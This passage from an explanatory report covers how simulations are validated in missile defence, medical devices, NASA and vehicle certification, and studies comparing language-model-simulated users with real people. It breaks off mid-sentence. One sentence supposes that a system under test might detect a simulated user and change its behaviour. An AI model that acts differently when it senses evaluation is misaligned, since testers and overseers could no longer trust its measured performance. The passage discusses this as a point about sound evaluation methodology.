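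- **Testers could not trace the simulated attack to the intelligence behind it.** In one ground test, a model of one part of the defence rejected the attack that the testers had supplied and ran its own internal version instead. The parts were then no longer responding to the same attack, although the purpose of the test was to see how they worked together. The test setup did not produce the data needed to rule out the same fault in other parts.

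The radar comparison found an error that made the defence look better than it was, so validation worked in that respect. But the test agency could only refuse accreditation, not stop the delivery. The documents that accompanied new capabilities did not identify which results came from unaccredited models, so a commander could plan to fire too few interceptors without knowing that the estimate came from an overly optimistic simulation. GAO recommended that the agency address its accreditation problems and communicate the models' limitations, and the department agreed.

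The Missile Defense Agency estimated that it needed $99 million over fiscal years 2017 to 2022 to accredit its models, on top of the $395.7 million it had requested for modelling and simulation. GAO later reported in its *Missile Defense* series that the agency had completed only about a third of its planned flight tests each year from 2010 to 2019. Each cancelled flight left less real data to compare the simulations with, but the shortage of flights was also a reason to rely more on simulation. GAO has since recommended that the agency use simulations that "fully represent stressing intercept conditions" when it assesses its next interceptor.

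### Fewer people to check the evidence

DOT&E, which checks how programmes apply the Manual, began to lose much of its staff less than six months after the Manual took effect.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of the Pentagon's operational test office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

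The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian positions at the office in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Senator Warren's office, citing GAO's briefing slides, gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised positions. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more weapons, weapons outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended, and reviewers need live data to check whether a simulation matches it.

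The number of weapons on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of the fall came from programmes that had completed testing or ended. If a programme leaves the list while still in development, accreditation is still compulsory, but DOT&E no longer reviews the validation plan or analyses the results. Most programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route to the field, also lack this review. Military Times reports that only 15 of roughly 110 were on the list in February 2026. Some DOT&E staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

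GAO's staff interviews suggest a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, though Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a weapon in which this had already happened. Checking from outside has also become harder. According to Senator Warren's office, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. Those reports included the fiscal 2024 account of the F-35 simulator and its next accreditation. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded an explanation in response to the removal.

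## How much validation do space, medical and vehicle engineering demand?

The US military lets the amount of validation vary with the importance of the decision. Medical and space engineers have turned the same idea into explicit scales, based on how much harm an error in the simulation would cause and how much other evidence could reveal the error. A simulation needs little validation if someone will test the real product before anyone relies on it, and far more if a patient's life depends on the simulation alone.

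### Model risk in medical devices

In 2018, the engineering society ASME published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews devices before they go on sale, built on that standard in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023). The agency had found that manufacturers often gave no clear reason for trusting their models. Its recommendations are not binding.

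A manufacturer starts with the *question of interest*, the specific question or decision that the model will help settle. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar, advised manufacturers to ask about the device or the patient rather than the model, and to be more precise than "Is the device safe?" His example was whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading.

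The *context of use* is the model's role in answering that question. It covers what engineers will simulate, how they will use the output and what other evidence they will have, such as laboratory, animal or clinical data.

*Model influence* is how much the answer relies on the simulation compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is the harm that a wrong answer could cause, from inconvenience to death. The FDA recommends considering both how likely and how severe the harm is. Influence and consequence together determine the *model risk*, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and a bad outcome.

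The manufacturer then plans its evidence to match the risk. The FDA recommends that every submission address software errors, numerical errors and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour. For each kind of evidence, the manufacturer defines several levels of rigour and chooses one. In a laboratory comparison, for example, the levels might range from testing one physical sample, to testing several, to testing enough for a statistical conclusion.

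Before gathering evidence, the manufacturer explains why the evidence it plans to gather would be enough, and it can ask the FDA for comments. Once it has the results, it has to explain again why the evidence is enough. If the model misses some of its goals, the manufacturer may still argue that the results are adequate. Oreskes and colleagues warned that modellers would be tempted to relax their criteria in this way, but a written plan at least makes the change visible.

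The guidance covers models built on first principles, such as the laws of physics or known mechanisms in the body. It excludes purely statistical and machine-learning models, so it doesn't cover a language model that plays a patient. The FDA has drafted a separate framework for AI models in drug regulation, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital-medicine society, that framework also combines model influence with decision consequence.

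### One implant at low and high influence

Suppose that a fracture in Pathmanathan's implant would mean another operation. The manufacturer could use the same simulation in two ways:

| | Low influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | It supplements physical fatigue tests on every size of implant. | It is the only evidence that a new size is strong enough. |
| If the simulation overstates the implant's strength | A real implant probably breaks in the laboratory. | A real implant may break in a patient. |
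| Reasonable validation | Engineers compare the simulation with several physical samples. | Engineers compare it with a statistically relevant number of samples, across the sizes and loads that matter. |

A fracture would be equally harmful in both cases. The high-influence use needs more validation because no later test would catch the simulation's error.

How accurate a model must be also depends on the margin of safety, as it did for the radiator model. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a study of simulated blood flow, proposes comparing a model's error with the gap between its prediction and the level at which damage begins. If the implant's metal cracks at a stress of 500 megapascals, an error of 50 doesn't matter when the simulation predicts 300, but when it predicts 460, the true stress could be 510 and the metal could crack.

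The scheme leaves much to judgement. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied V&V 40 to two uses of a simulation of a titanium plate that holds a broken rib together. They rated the simulation's influence high when it was the only evidence that extra screw holes would not weaken the plate, and medium when it accompanied laboratory tests of new pre-bent shapes. They rated the consequence medium in both cases, because a broken plate could injure the patient or require another operation.

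Park and Lee carried out one set of checks at the stricter level for both uses, so the lower rating saved no work. It affected only how closely the model had to match the laboratory results. The model's predictions were within 5% of the bending test results. The model also predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, but nobody tested a plate with the extra holes.

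Even the stricter checks were modest in places. Park and Lee tested several plates, but too few to be statistically relevant, and they used a single loading condition, the lowest grade for that factor. They accordingly limit their claim to titanium rib plates of the same family in this one bending test. They chose the grades by professional judgement, and the FDA's guidance does not set a required level for any type of submission, so a high risk rating does not guarantee strong evidence.

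### NASA's scales

NASA developed its rules for simulation after the Columbia accident. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), also begins with influence and consequence, and offers a matrix that projects can adjust:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Optional | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
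| 4: Significant | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| 3: Moderate | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| 2: Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion | Discretion |
| 1: Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion |

"Full" means that the simulation is a clear candidate for following every requirement in the standard. "Discretion" means that the project's managers decide together with NASA's technical authority, and "Optional" means that there is no pressing reason to apply the standard. The simulation's influence is "controlling" when it is the only information available and "negligible" when engineers have ample test data from the real system in its real environment. Catastrophic consequences include death, permanent disability and the total loss of hardware.

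Engineers then rate the simulation from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern how they developed it: the origin and quality of the data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the process. The other six concern a particular use of it:

- how closely this use resembles the permitted and previous uses
- the origin and quality of the inputs
- how well the engineers understand the uncertainty in the results
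- how well they know which inputs change the results most
- technical review of the analysis
- management of the process

The validation scale shows how demanding the upper levels are. The airline examples are invented:

| Level | NASA's condition | Equivalent for a simulated airline customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is insufficient evidence. | Nobody has checked the simulated customer. |
| 1 | The design of the model is right for the stated problem. | Staff agree that the written description fits their customers. |
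| 2 | At least some important results match a similar system. | Simulated customers abandon chats about as often as customers of a comparable airline. |
| 3 | All important results match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range. | They match the airline's own customers in a staged trial that covers most kinds of request. |
| 4 | All results match the real system in its actual environment, over its full range. | They match customers in the live service, for every kind of request. |

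A simulation must meet every condition of a level to earn it. NASA also warns against combining the factors into one score, which could hide a lack of validation behind excellent record-keeping.

The standard requires engineers to determine and report these levels, but each project sets its own minimum thresholds. In a talk about an earlier version of the standard, NASA (2010) explained that the scale rates the rigour of the process, on the premise that more rigorous work generally gives more credible results. It stressed that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". Five of NASA's ten centres said no when asked in 2008 whether they agreed with adopting the standard.

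### Reporting the result to a decision-maker

Because NASA sets no pass mark, much depends on what the decision-maker learns about the simulation. The report must estimate the uncertainty in the results, in numbers or in words, or state clearly that no estimate exists. It must include the ratings on all eleven factors and show where they fall short of the project's thresholds. It also lists the findings of any technical reviews, the qualifications of the people who built and ran the simulation, the risks of relying on the simulation, and the reasons for accepting those risks.

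Engineers must include warnings about unmet criteria, broken assumptions, error messages, known defects and waived requirements, and estimate how each affects the result. If they used the simulation outside its domain of validation, they must also include a warning that states the limit, how far they exceeded it and how this could affect the results. This rule would have required the Crater analysis to include a warning about the size of the foam. Reporting dissenting technical opinions is recommended but not required.

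A short version for the airline might read: "The agent completed 85% of simulated refunds, give or take 5 points. Validation reached level 2 against a target of 3, because we compared only typed refund requests. We have no real data on telephone calls." A manager who reads this can still approve the agent for telephone calls, but will know that the evidence is missing.

### The virtual patients that replaced animal trials

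In diabetes research, a regulator has accepted a simulated population of patients in place of live tests. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An "artificial pancreas" is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump joined by an algorithm that sets the dose. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that ordinary software tests cannot show that such an algorithm is safe, because each dose changes the patient's glucose, which affects the next reading and the next dose. Testers therefore have to examine the algorithm and the body together.

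The Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for this purpose, known as UVA/Padova. It repeats four steps:

1. A model of the patient calculates blood glucose from meals and insulin, using equations for the stomach, the gut and the movement of glucose and insulin through the body.
2. A model of the sensor reads the glucose level with realistic errors.
3. The algorithm under test chooses a dose.
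4. A model of the pump delivers the dose, including the pump's own errors and the time insulin takes to pass through the skin.

The equations are the same for every virtual patient, but the parameters differ. As *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes it, each patient is a list of parameters, $\theta_i$, from a joint probability distribution:

$$\theta_i \sim p(\theta)$$

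A joint distribution records which values occur together. If the developers had drawn each parameter separately, they could have produced patients with combinations of traits that no real person has.

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that Kovatchev and colleagues drew 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children in this way, and that simulated results agreed with measurements in living subjects. *Diabetes Technology* says the developers matched characteristics such as weight and daily insulin dose to the range seen in real people. It adds that the simulator runs 24 hours of treatment in under two seconds, so testing an algorithm on all 300 patients for a simulated day takes about ten minutes.

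In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials, but only in the preclinical testing of these algorithms. The 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so a virtual patient's glucose responded identically to the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. The developers added these changes in a 2017 version, which they calibrated with detailed measurements of how people absorb a meal. Its simulated daily glucose curves closely matched readings from real sensors. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the change as extending the simulator's domain of validity from single meals to several meals.

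Older versions still have the original limit. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version without the daily changes and acknowledged that this could limit what its multi-meal simulations could show. That version also has only about 30 virtual patients, so a test can easily miss a rare bad reaction, and even a test with 300 patients will miss a reaction that the equations leave out.

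The simulator replaced animal trials, which are an imperfect guide to human patients, but it did not replace human trials. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good performance in simulation "does not guarantee" good performance in people. Researchers can use simulation to try extreme situations, check that an algorithm is stable and discard poor designs before a clinical trial. An algorithm that passes still has to work in people before patients rely on it, which limits the simulation's influence, in the FDA's terms, on the final decision. A simulated airline customer could play a similar role if its developers knew how traits such as patience and honesty vary together in real customers, and if a supervised trial with real customers followed.

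### Virtual tests of automated vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the certification of vehicles that can drive without human intervention. Manufacturers that use virtual tests as evidence have to show the credibility of their "virtual toolchain", the linked programs that simulate the road, the sensors and the car. An AI model may generate some of the scenes. Barbedienne and colleagues write that the rules concern the team's experience, proof that supports the simulation, and traceable documentation. They describe the regulation as general and qualitative, and aimed at certification rather than scientific rigour.

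Under general rules of this kind, the amount of physical testing depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim and what the approval authority will accept, not on a fixed ratio of physical to virtual tests. The automated driving guidelines from the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations also combine virtual tests with other evidence, including track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use.

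A hypothetical braking test shows why the whole toolchain needs physical checks. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the manufacturer can tolerate an error of 3 metres in its stopping distance. The simulated sensor detects a pedestrian 0.2 seconds too early, which shortens the simulated stopping distance by 2.8 metres. The simulated brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second squared instead of the real 7.5, which shortens the distance by another 0.8 metres. Each error is within the 3-metre tolerance, but together they make the simulated car stop 3.6 metres sooner than the real one would.

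The sensor's error grows in proportion to speed, while the brakes' error grows with the square of speed. At 100 km/h, the sensor's error is 5.6 metres and the brakes' is 3.2, for a total of 8.8. Track tests at 50 km/h would therefore understate the error at 100 km/h, and the manufacturer would need physical tests at both speeds.

Such comparisons are not always possible. Barbedienne and colleagues note that real data for the complete assembly are often unavailable early in a design, or when a carmaker and its suppliers cannot share test results. Suppliers may also deliver their models in a compiled form that protects their know-how and makes the models harder to inspect. The carmaker then has to rely largely on the supplier's statements about the models' credibility, with few ways to check them. It can still vary the output of each supplied model and see how much the stopping distance changes.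 In the braking example, this would show that the sensor affects stopping distance most at both speeds, so the carmaker should test the sensor first.

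## Do simulated users behave like real people, and do they predict harm to them?

Simulated users are usually more polite and patient than real people, and they give the system under test more information at the start. When researchers have run the same tasks with both, these differences have mostly made the system look better than it was. Even a simulator that resembles people may not predict how often the system will fail them.

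### The same tasks with people and with models

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 adults in the United States with 31 language models playing the same τ-bench customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation. After each conversation, the human participants filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups of people each covered the full set of tasks, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another.

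The agent succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail on 22% of tasks, but it failed on 36% with people.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About 15% of people's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

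Simulated customers also made things easier for the agent when it made a mistake. After the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one human participant only repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing a customer, apologised and asked the agent to add bags to a booking it had already found. The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the rest, because the researchers counted certain words and phrases in all the customers' messages without checking that each one followed a mistake.

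### A score for resemblance

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour. For each kind of behaviour, such as polite messages, they compare the simulator's figure $M$ with the figure for people, $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

A behaviour scores 100 when the figures for simulated users and real people are identical. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Averaging the scores for related behaviours gives $D_1$ to $D_4$.

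The fifth part concerns results. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers, $\hat{p}_{sim}$, and with people, $\hat{p}_{human}$, at each level:

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \hat{p}_{sim}(b) - \hat{p}_{human}(b) \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks at level $b$ and $N$ is the total. This "expected calibration error" is zero if the simulator gives the right success rate at every level. The sixth part, Eval, measures how closely a model's survey answers match people's answers about the same conversations. The index is the plain average:

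$$USI = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - ECE) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The table shows the scores for people compared with one another, for the best simulator, and for a model that its developers trained specifically to play users:

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style ($D_1$) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information given ($D_2$) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
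| Clarification and certainty ($D_3$) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors ($D_4$) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate, $100(1 - ECE)$ | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Survey answers (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **62.0** |

A simulator with a high index can still predict the agent's success rate poorly. GPT-5.1 had the fourth-highest index of the 31 models, 73.5, but a calibration error of 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest calibration error, 0.081, which equals the error between groups of people, even though its index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest. A developer who wants to estimate a failure rate should therefore look at the calibration error first. Newer and more capable models were reliably better simulators only among OpenAI's GPT models.

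The participants' surveys also cast doubt on τ-bench's automatic score. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Part of the disagreement comes from refusals, because the program usually passes an agent that correctly refuses a request, while the customer leaves without what they wanted. Faulty answer keys may also contribute. But customers' opinions don't measure safety, because someone who receives a refund that the policy forbids will probably call the conversation a success.

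A language model's survey answers cannot replace the participants' answers. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale.

### Hard tasks, easy tasks and different speakers

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score considerably. *Lost in Simulation* reports that the same agent, GPT-4o, passed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two developers could therefore publish scores almost nine points apart for the same product.

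The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each attempted four of 18 tasks. The set had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent passed in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. On the hardest tasks, the agent failed every simulated run but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

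The result for the hardest tasks seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who concluded that simulators create an "easy mode" for the agent. The two findings are compatible for three reasons:

- **The averages agree.** Over all six levels, the simulated success rate was 50%, while the rate with US participants was 45.2%. Simulation made the agent look better overall, even though it made the hardest tasks look worse.
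- **The selection of tasks exaggerates the gap at the extremes.** The hardest tasks were those with no successes in five simulated runs, so people could only match or beat the simulated rate. A task that the agent really passes 20% of the time with a simulated customer will fail five times in a row about one time in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). It would then enter the hardest group with a recorded rate of zero.
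- **An easy customer cannot rescue every task.** If the agent misreads an unusual request in the same way each time, a cooperative simulated customer may accept the mistake each time. Some real customers will phrase the request differently or object. This is a plausible explanation that the experiment did not test.

Selection explains the overestimate on the moderate tasks less easily. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

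The average for all US participants also combines groups with very different success rates. The agent passed 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

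The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for one group of Americans and about 11 points too high for the other. A developer who tested only with the simulator would not have known the second group was getting worse service.

Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. People misunderstood instructions or followed them only partly, which an agent for the public has to handle.

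### Medical advice for people and simulated patients

Misunderstandings are more dangerous when someone is deciding whether to call an ambulance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people make such decisions, and whether simulated patients would have predicted the outcome.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the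 National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

For the simulated version, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model. They instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use plain language and not add symptoms. It consulted the same three models in 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
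|---|---|---|
| The three models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a language model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

Information was lost in both directions between the people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary details. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around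 the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The simulation reproduced some of this loss. Simulated patients named a relevant condition less often than the models alone, though much more often than people. But they did about as well as the models alone at choosing a course of action. One likely reason is that telling a language model to have no medical knowledge does not remove what it learned in training, so it may still recognise which symptoms matter and which advice is sound.

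A simulator with the wrong average could still be useful if it showed which situations are most dangerous. Bean and colleagues checked this by plotting people's accuracy in each scenario against the simulated patients' accuracy and fitting a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean people did 10 points better wherever simulated patients did 10 points better, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For choosing a course of action, the slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. There were only ten scenarios per model and the margins of error were as large as ±0.51, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But a developer who used these simulated patients to decide which illnesses needed more work could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

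The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Such uniformity could also help explain why some τ-bench tasks seemed impossible in simulation but not with people.

The study provides only limited evidence about harm. Participants read about an illness they did not have, so wrong answers hurt nobody, and real patients may describe their own symptoms better or worse. The conversations took place in 2024 with models that are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, and newer simulated patients may be more realistic, but a developer would need to run a new comparison with people to find out. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such healthcare systems with real users before any public release.

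### Expert ratings and people's own reports

Harm from a mental health chatbot depends largely on the user's state of mind, which a transcript may not reveal. Testers could ask clinicians whether a simulated patient's conversations look realistic, or they could compare the simulated patient with what real patients report and what happens to them afterwards. A study of online shopping suggests that these two checks may give different results.

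In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. After each task, the shoppers reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn. Other people and a language model then rated the shoppers' feelings from the transcripts alone.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The model and the outside readers agreed fairly well with each other about satisfaction (0.58). They agreed much less with the shoppers themselves (about 0.17 for the model and 0.16 for the readers), so their shared impression was mostly wrong about individual shoppers.

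Clinicians may be better at recognising distress than untrained readers are at recognising a shopper's frustration. But their ratings only show developers whether a simulated patient matches what clinicians expect. Developers would need patients' own reports to find out whether it matches real patients, and follow-up of real users to find out whether it predicts harm.

### Telling the simulator to be more human

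The cheapest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried one on GPT-5-mini in 50 tasks. They asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Some habits moved closer to people's and others moved further away:

| Behaviour | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
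| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that contain a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that express emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Overall, the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A developer can therefore follow a sensible list of human traits and end up with a worse simulator, although a test of one prompt and one model does not show that prompting can never work.

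A change that lowers a simulator's error for one group of users can raise it for another. In one *Lost in Simulation* test, researchers told the simulated customer to be polite only sparingly. The calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. In a separate test, they gave the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city. The error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. A developer would need results from real people in each group to tell which of these changes were improvements.

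### Learning from real conversations

Developers can also build simulators from records of what users wrote. One example is UserLM-8B, a small language model trained to write the user's side of a conversation. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it scored lower than most general-purpose models. It gave nearly twice as many details per message (such as order numbers and email addresses) as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

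The agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8B's weakness at following complicated instructions, rather than to its being a tougher and more realistic test. If a simulated customer loses track of which flight it is supposed to change, the agent will fail, but that failure is weak evidence about the agent.

According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), RealUserSim prompts a general-purpose model with a profile that a language model has extracted from a real person's conversations. The profile contains demographic details, instructions on how to behave and examples of the person's messages. In the paper's tests, the profiles came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

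Such profiles keep together traits that occur together in a person, much as the UVA/Padova simulator preserves realistic combinations of bodily traits. And unlike a recording, a profile lets the simulated user respond to whatever a new system says. But the people in WildChat are not a sample of an airline's customers or a clinic's patients. The model also receives the profile as written instructions and may exaggerate the traits they describe, as GPT-5-mini did with uncertainty.

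*SimulatorArena* is a benchmark of 909 conversations between people and language models on mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulated users with profiles of the people's backgrounds and writing styles gave the assistants ratings close to those people gave. This supports using simulated users to compare how helpful assistants are at these tasks. Predicting rare or serious harm is harder, because people's ratings of an assistant may not reflect harm they did not notice.

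A developer with existing users can check a simulator against those users' conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes a method that extracts the task from each real conversation and has the simulator attempt the same task with a chatbot. The method then compares the two sets of conversations on eight aspects, including emotion, knowledge and errors. It compares whole sets because the simulated users should show the same mix of behaviour as the real ones, but none of them needs to match a particular person.

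### Testing simulated users with a bad assistant

A simulator that matches past conversations may still be inaccurate for a new system, because people react differently when the system behaves differently. A safety test usually involves a system that nobody has used yet, so the simulator has to be accurate outside the conditions that produced its data.

Meshi and colleagues devised a test of this called *counterfactual validation*. Without telling the shoppers, they randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, went off on tangents and searched poorly. Shoppers reported more frustration and less satisfaction on these tasks. The researchers then built simulated shoppers from conversations with the good assistant only, and had them talk to the bad one. If the simulated shoppers had learned how people react, they should show more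 frustration too.

The researchers tested three simulators. The first had only written instructions, including one to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn. For the third, they trained the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on the human conversations.

*ConvApparel*, Google's summary of the work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), reports that the simulator with only instructions stayed "unnaturally polite and patient" with the bad assistant. The other two simulators had no conversations with that assistant in their data, but they still became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had.

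None of the three passed for human. A program trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Even a much simpler program using only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A simulated user can therefore be easy to detect and still react to a bad assistant in roughly the right way. Detection matters only if the system under test also detects the simulation and changes its behaviour.

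The results cover one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop. The measure of frustration came from a language model, which tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants. Most importantly for safety, the bad assistant was unhelpful rather than dangerous. Shoppers can easily see that they have been shown the wrong shoes, but patients may not notice that confident medical advice is wrong. A developer could use the same method for medical chatbots by having volunteers read invented cases and consult an assistant that makes planned mistakes. The developer could explain the mistakes to the volunteers afterwards, then check whether simulated patients accept the bad advice as often as the volunteers did.

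### When the experiment changes the user

Developers often use simulated users to compare two versions of a system, assuming that any faults in the simulator will affect both equally. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption can fail because changing the system can also change the kind of person being simulated.

In their example, a developer compares two health coaches and tells the simulated user only that he is a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other speaks more generally. The language model playing the user writes whatever fits the conversation so far. In its training data, people who have technical conversations about exercise are more often serious athletes, so the user tends to become an athlete when he talks to the technical coach and may be less active when he talks to the other. The developer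 is then no longer comparing the coaches on the same man.

In a real randomised trial, participants are who they are before they meet either coach, so both coaches get the same mix of people. In the simulation, the mix depends on the coach. If $w_{k \mid a}$ is the share of simulated users who become type $k$ with coach $a$, and $f_{k,a}$ is the rate at which that coach leaves them dissatisfied, the overall rate is:

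$$R_a^{sim} = \sum_k w_{k \mid a} f_{k,a}$$

Suppose that both coaches leave 10% of athletes and 50% of inactive people dissatisfied, and that half of real users are athletes. Each coach then leaves 30% of real users dissatisfied. If 80% of simulated users become athletes with the technical coach and 30% do with the general one, the simulated dissatisfaction rates are 18% for the technical coach and 38% for the general one. The technical coach seems far better, although the two are equally good. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated users "user drift". It is a form of confounding, in which a hidden difference between the groups distorts the comparison.

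Drift could make a safer system look more dangerous. For example, one version of a mental-health chatbot might ask about suicidal thoughts while another does not. The question might lead the language model simulating the patient to portray someone more severely ill, who then does worse. The developer might conclude that the question caused harm.

A real user's mood may change during a conversation, and a good simulator should reproduce that, as two of the simulated shoppers did with the bad assistant. But a user's age, race or medical history should not depend on which version of the system they met. Lin and colleagues therefore propose asking the simulated user, after the conversation, about traits that the system could not have changed. They compare the answers from the two versions using the total variation distance:

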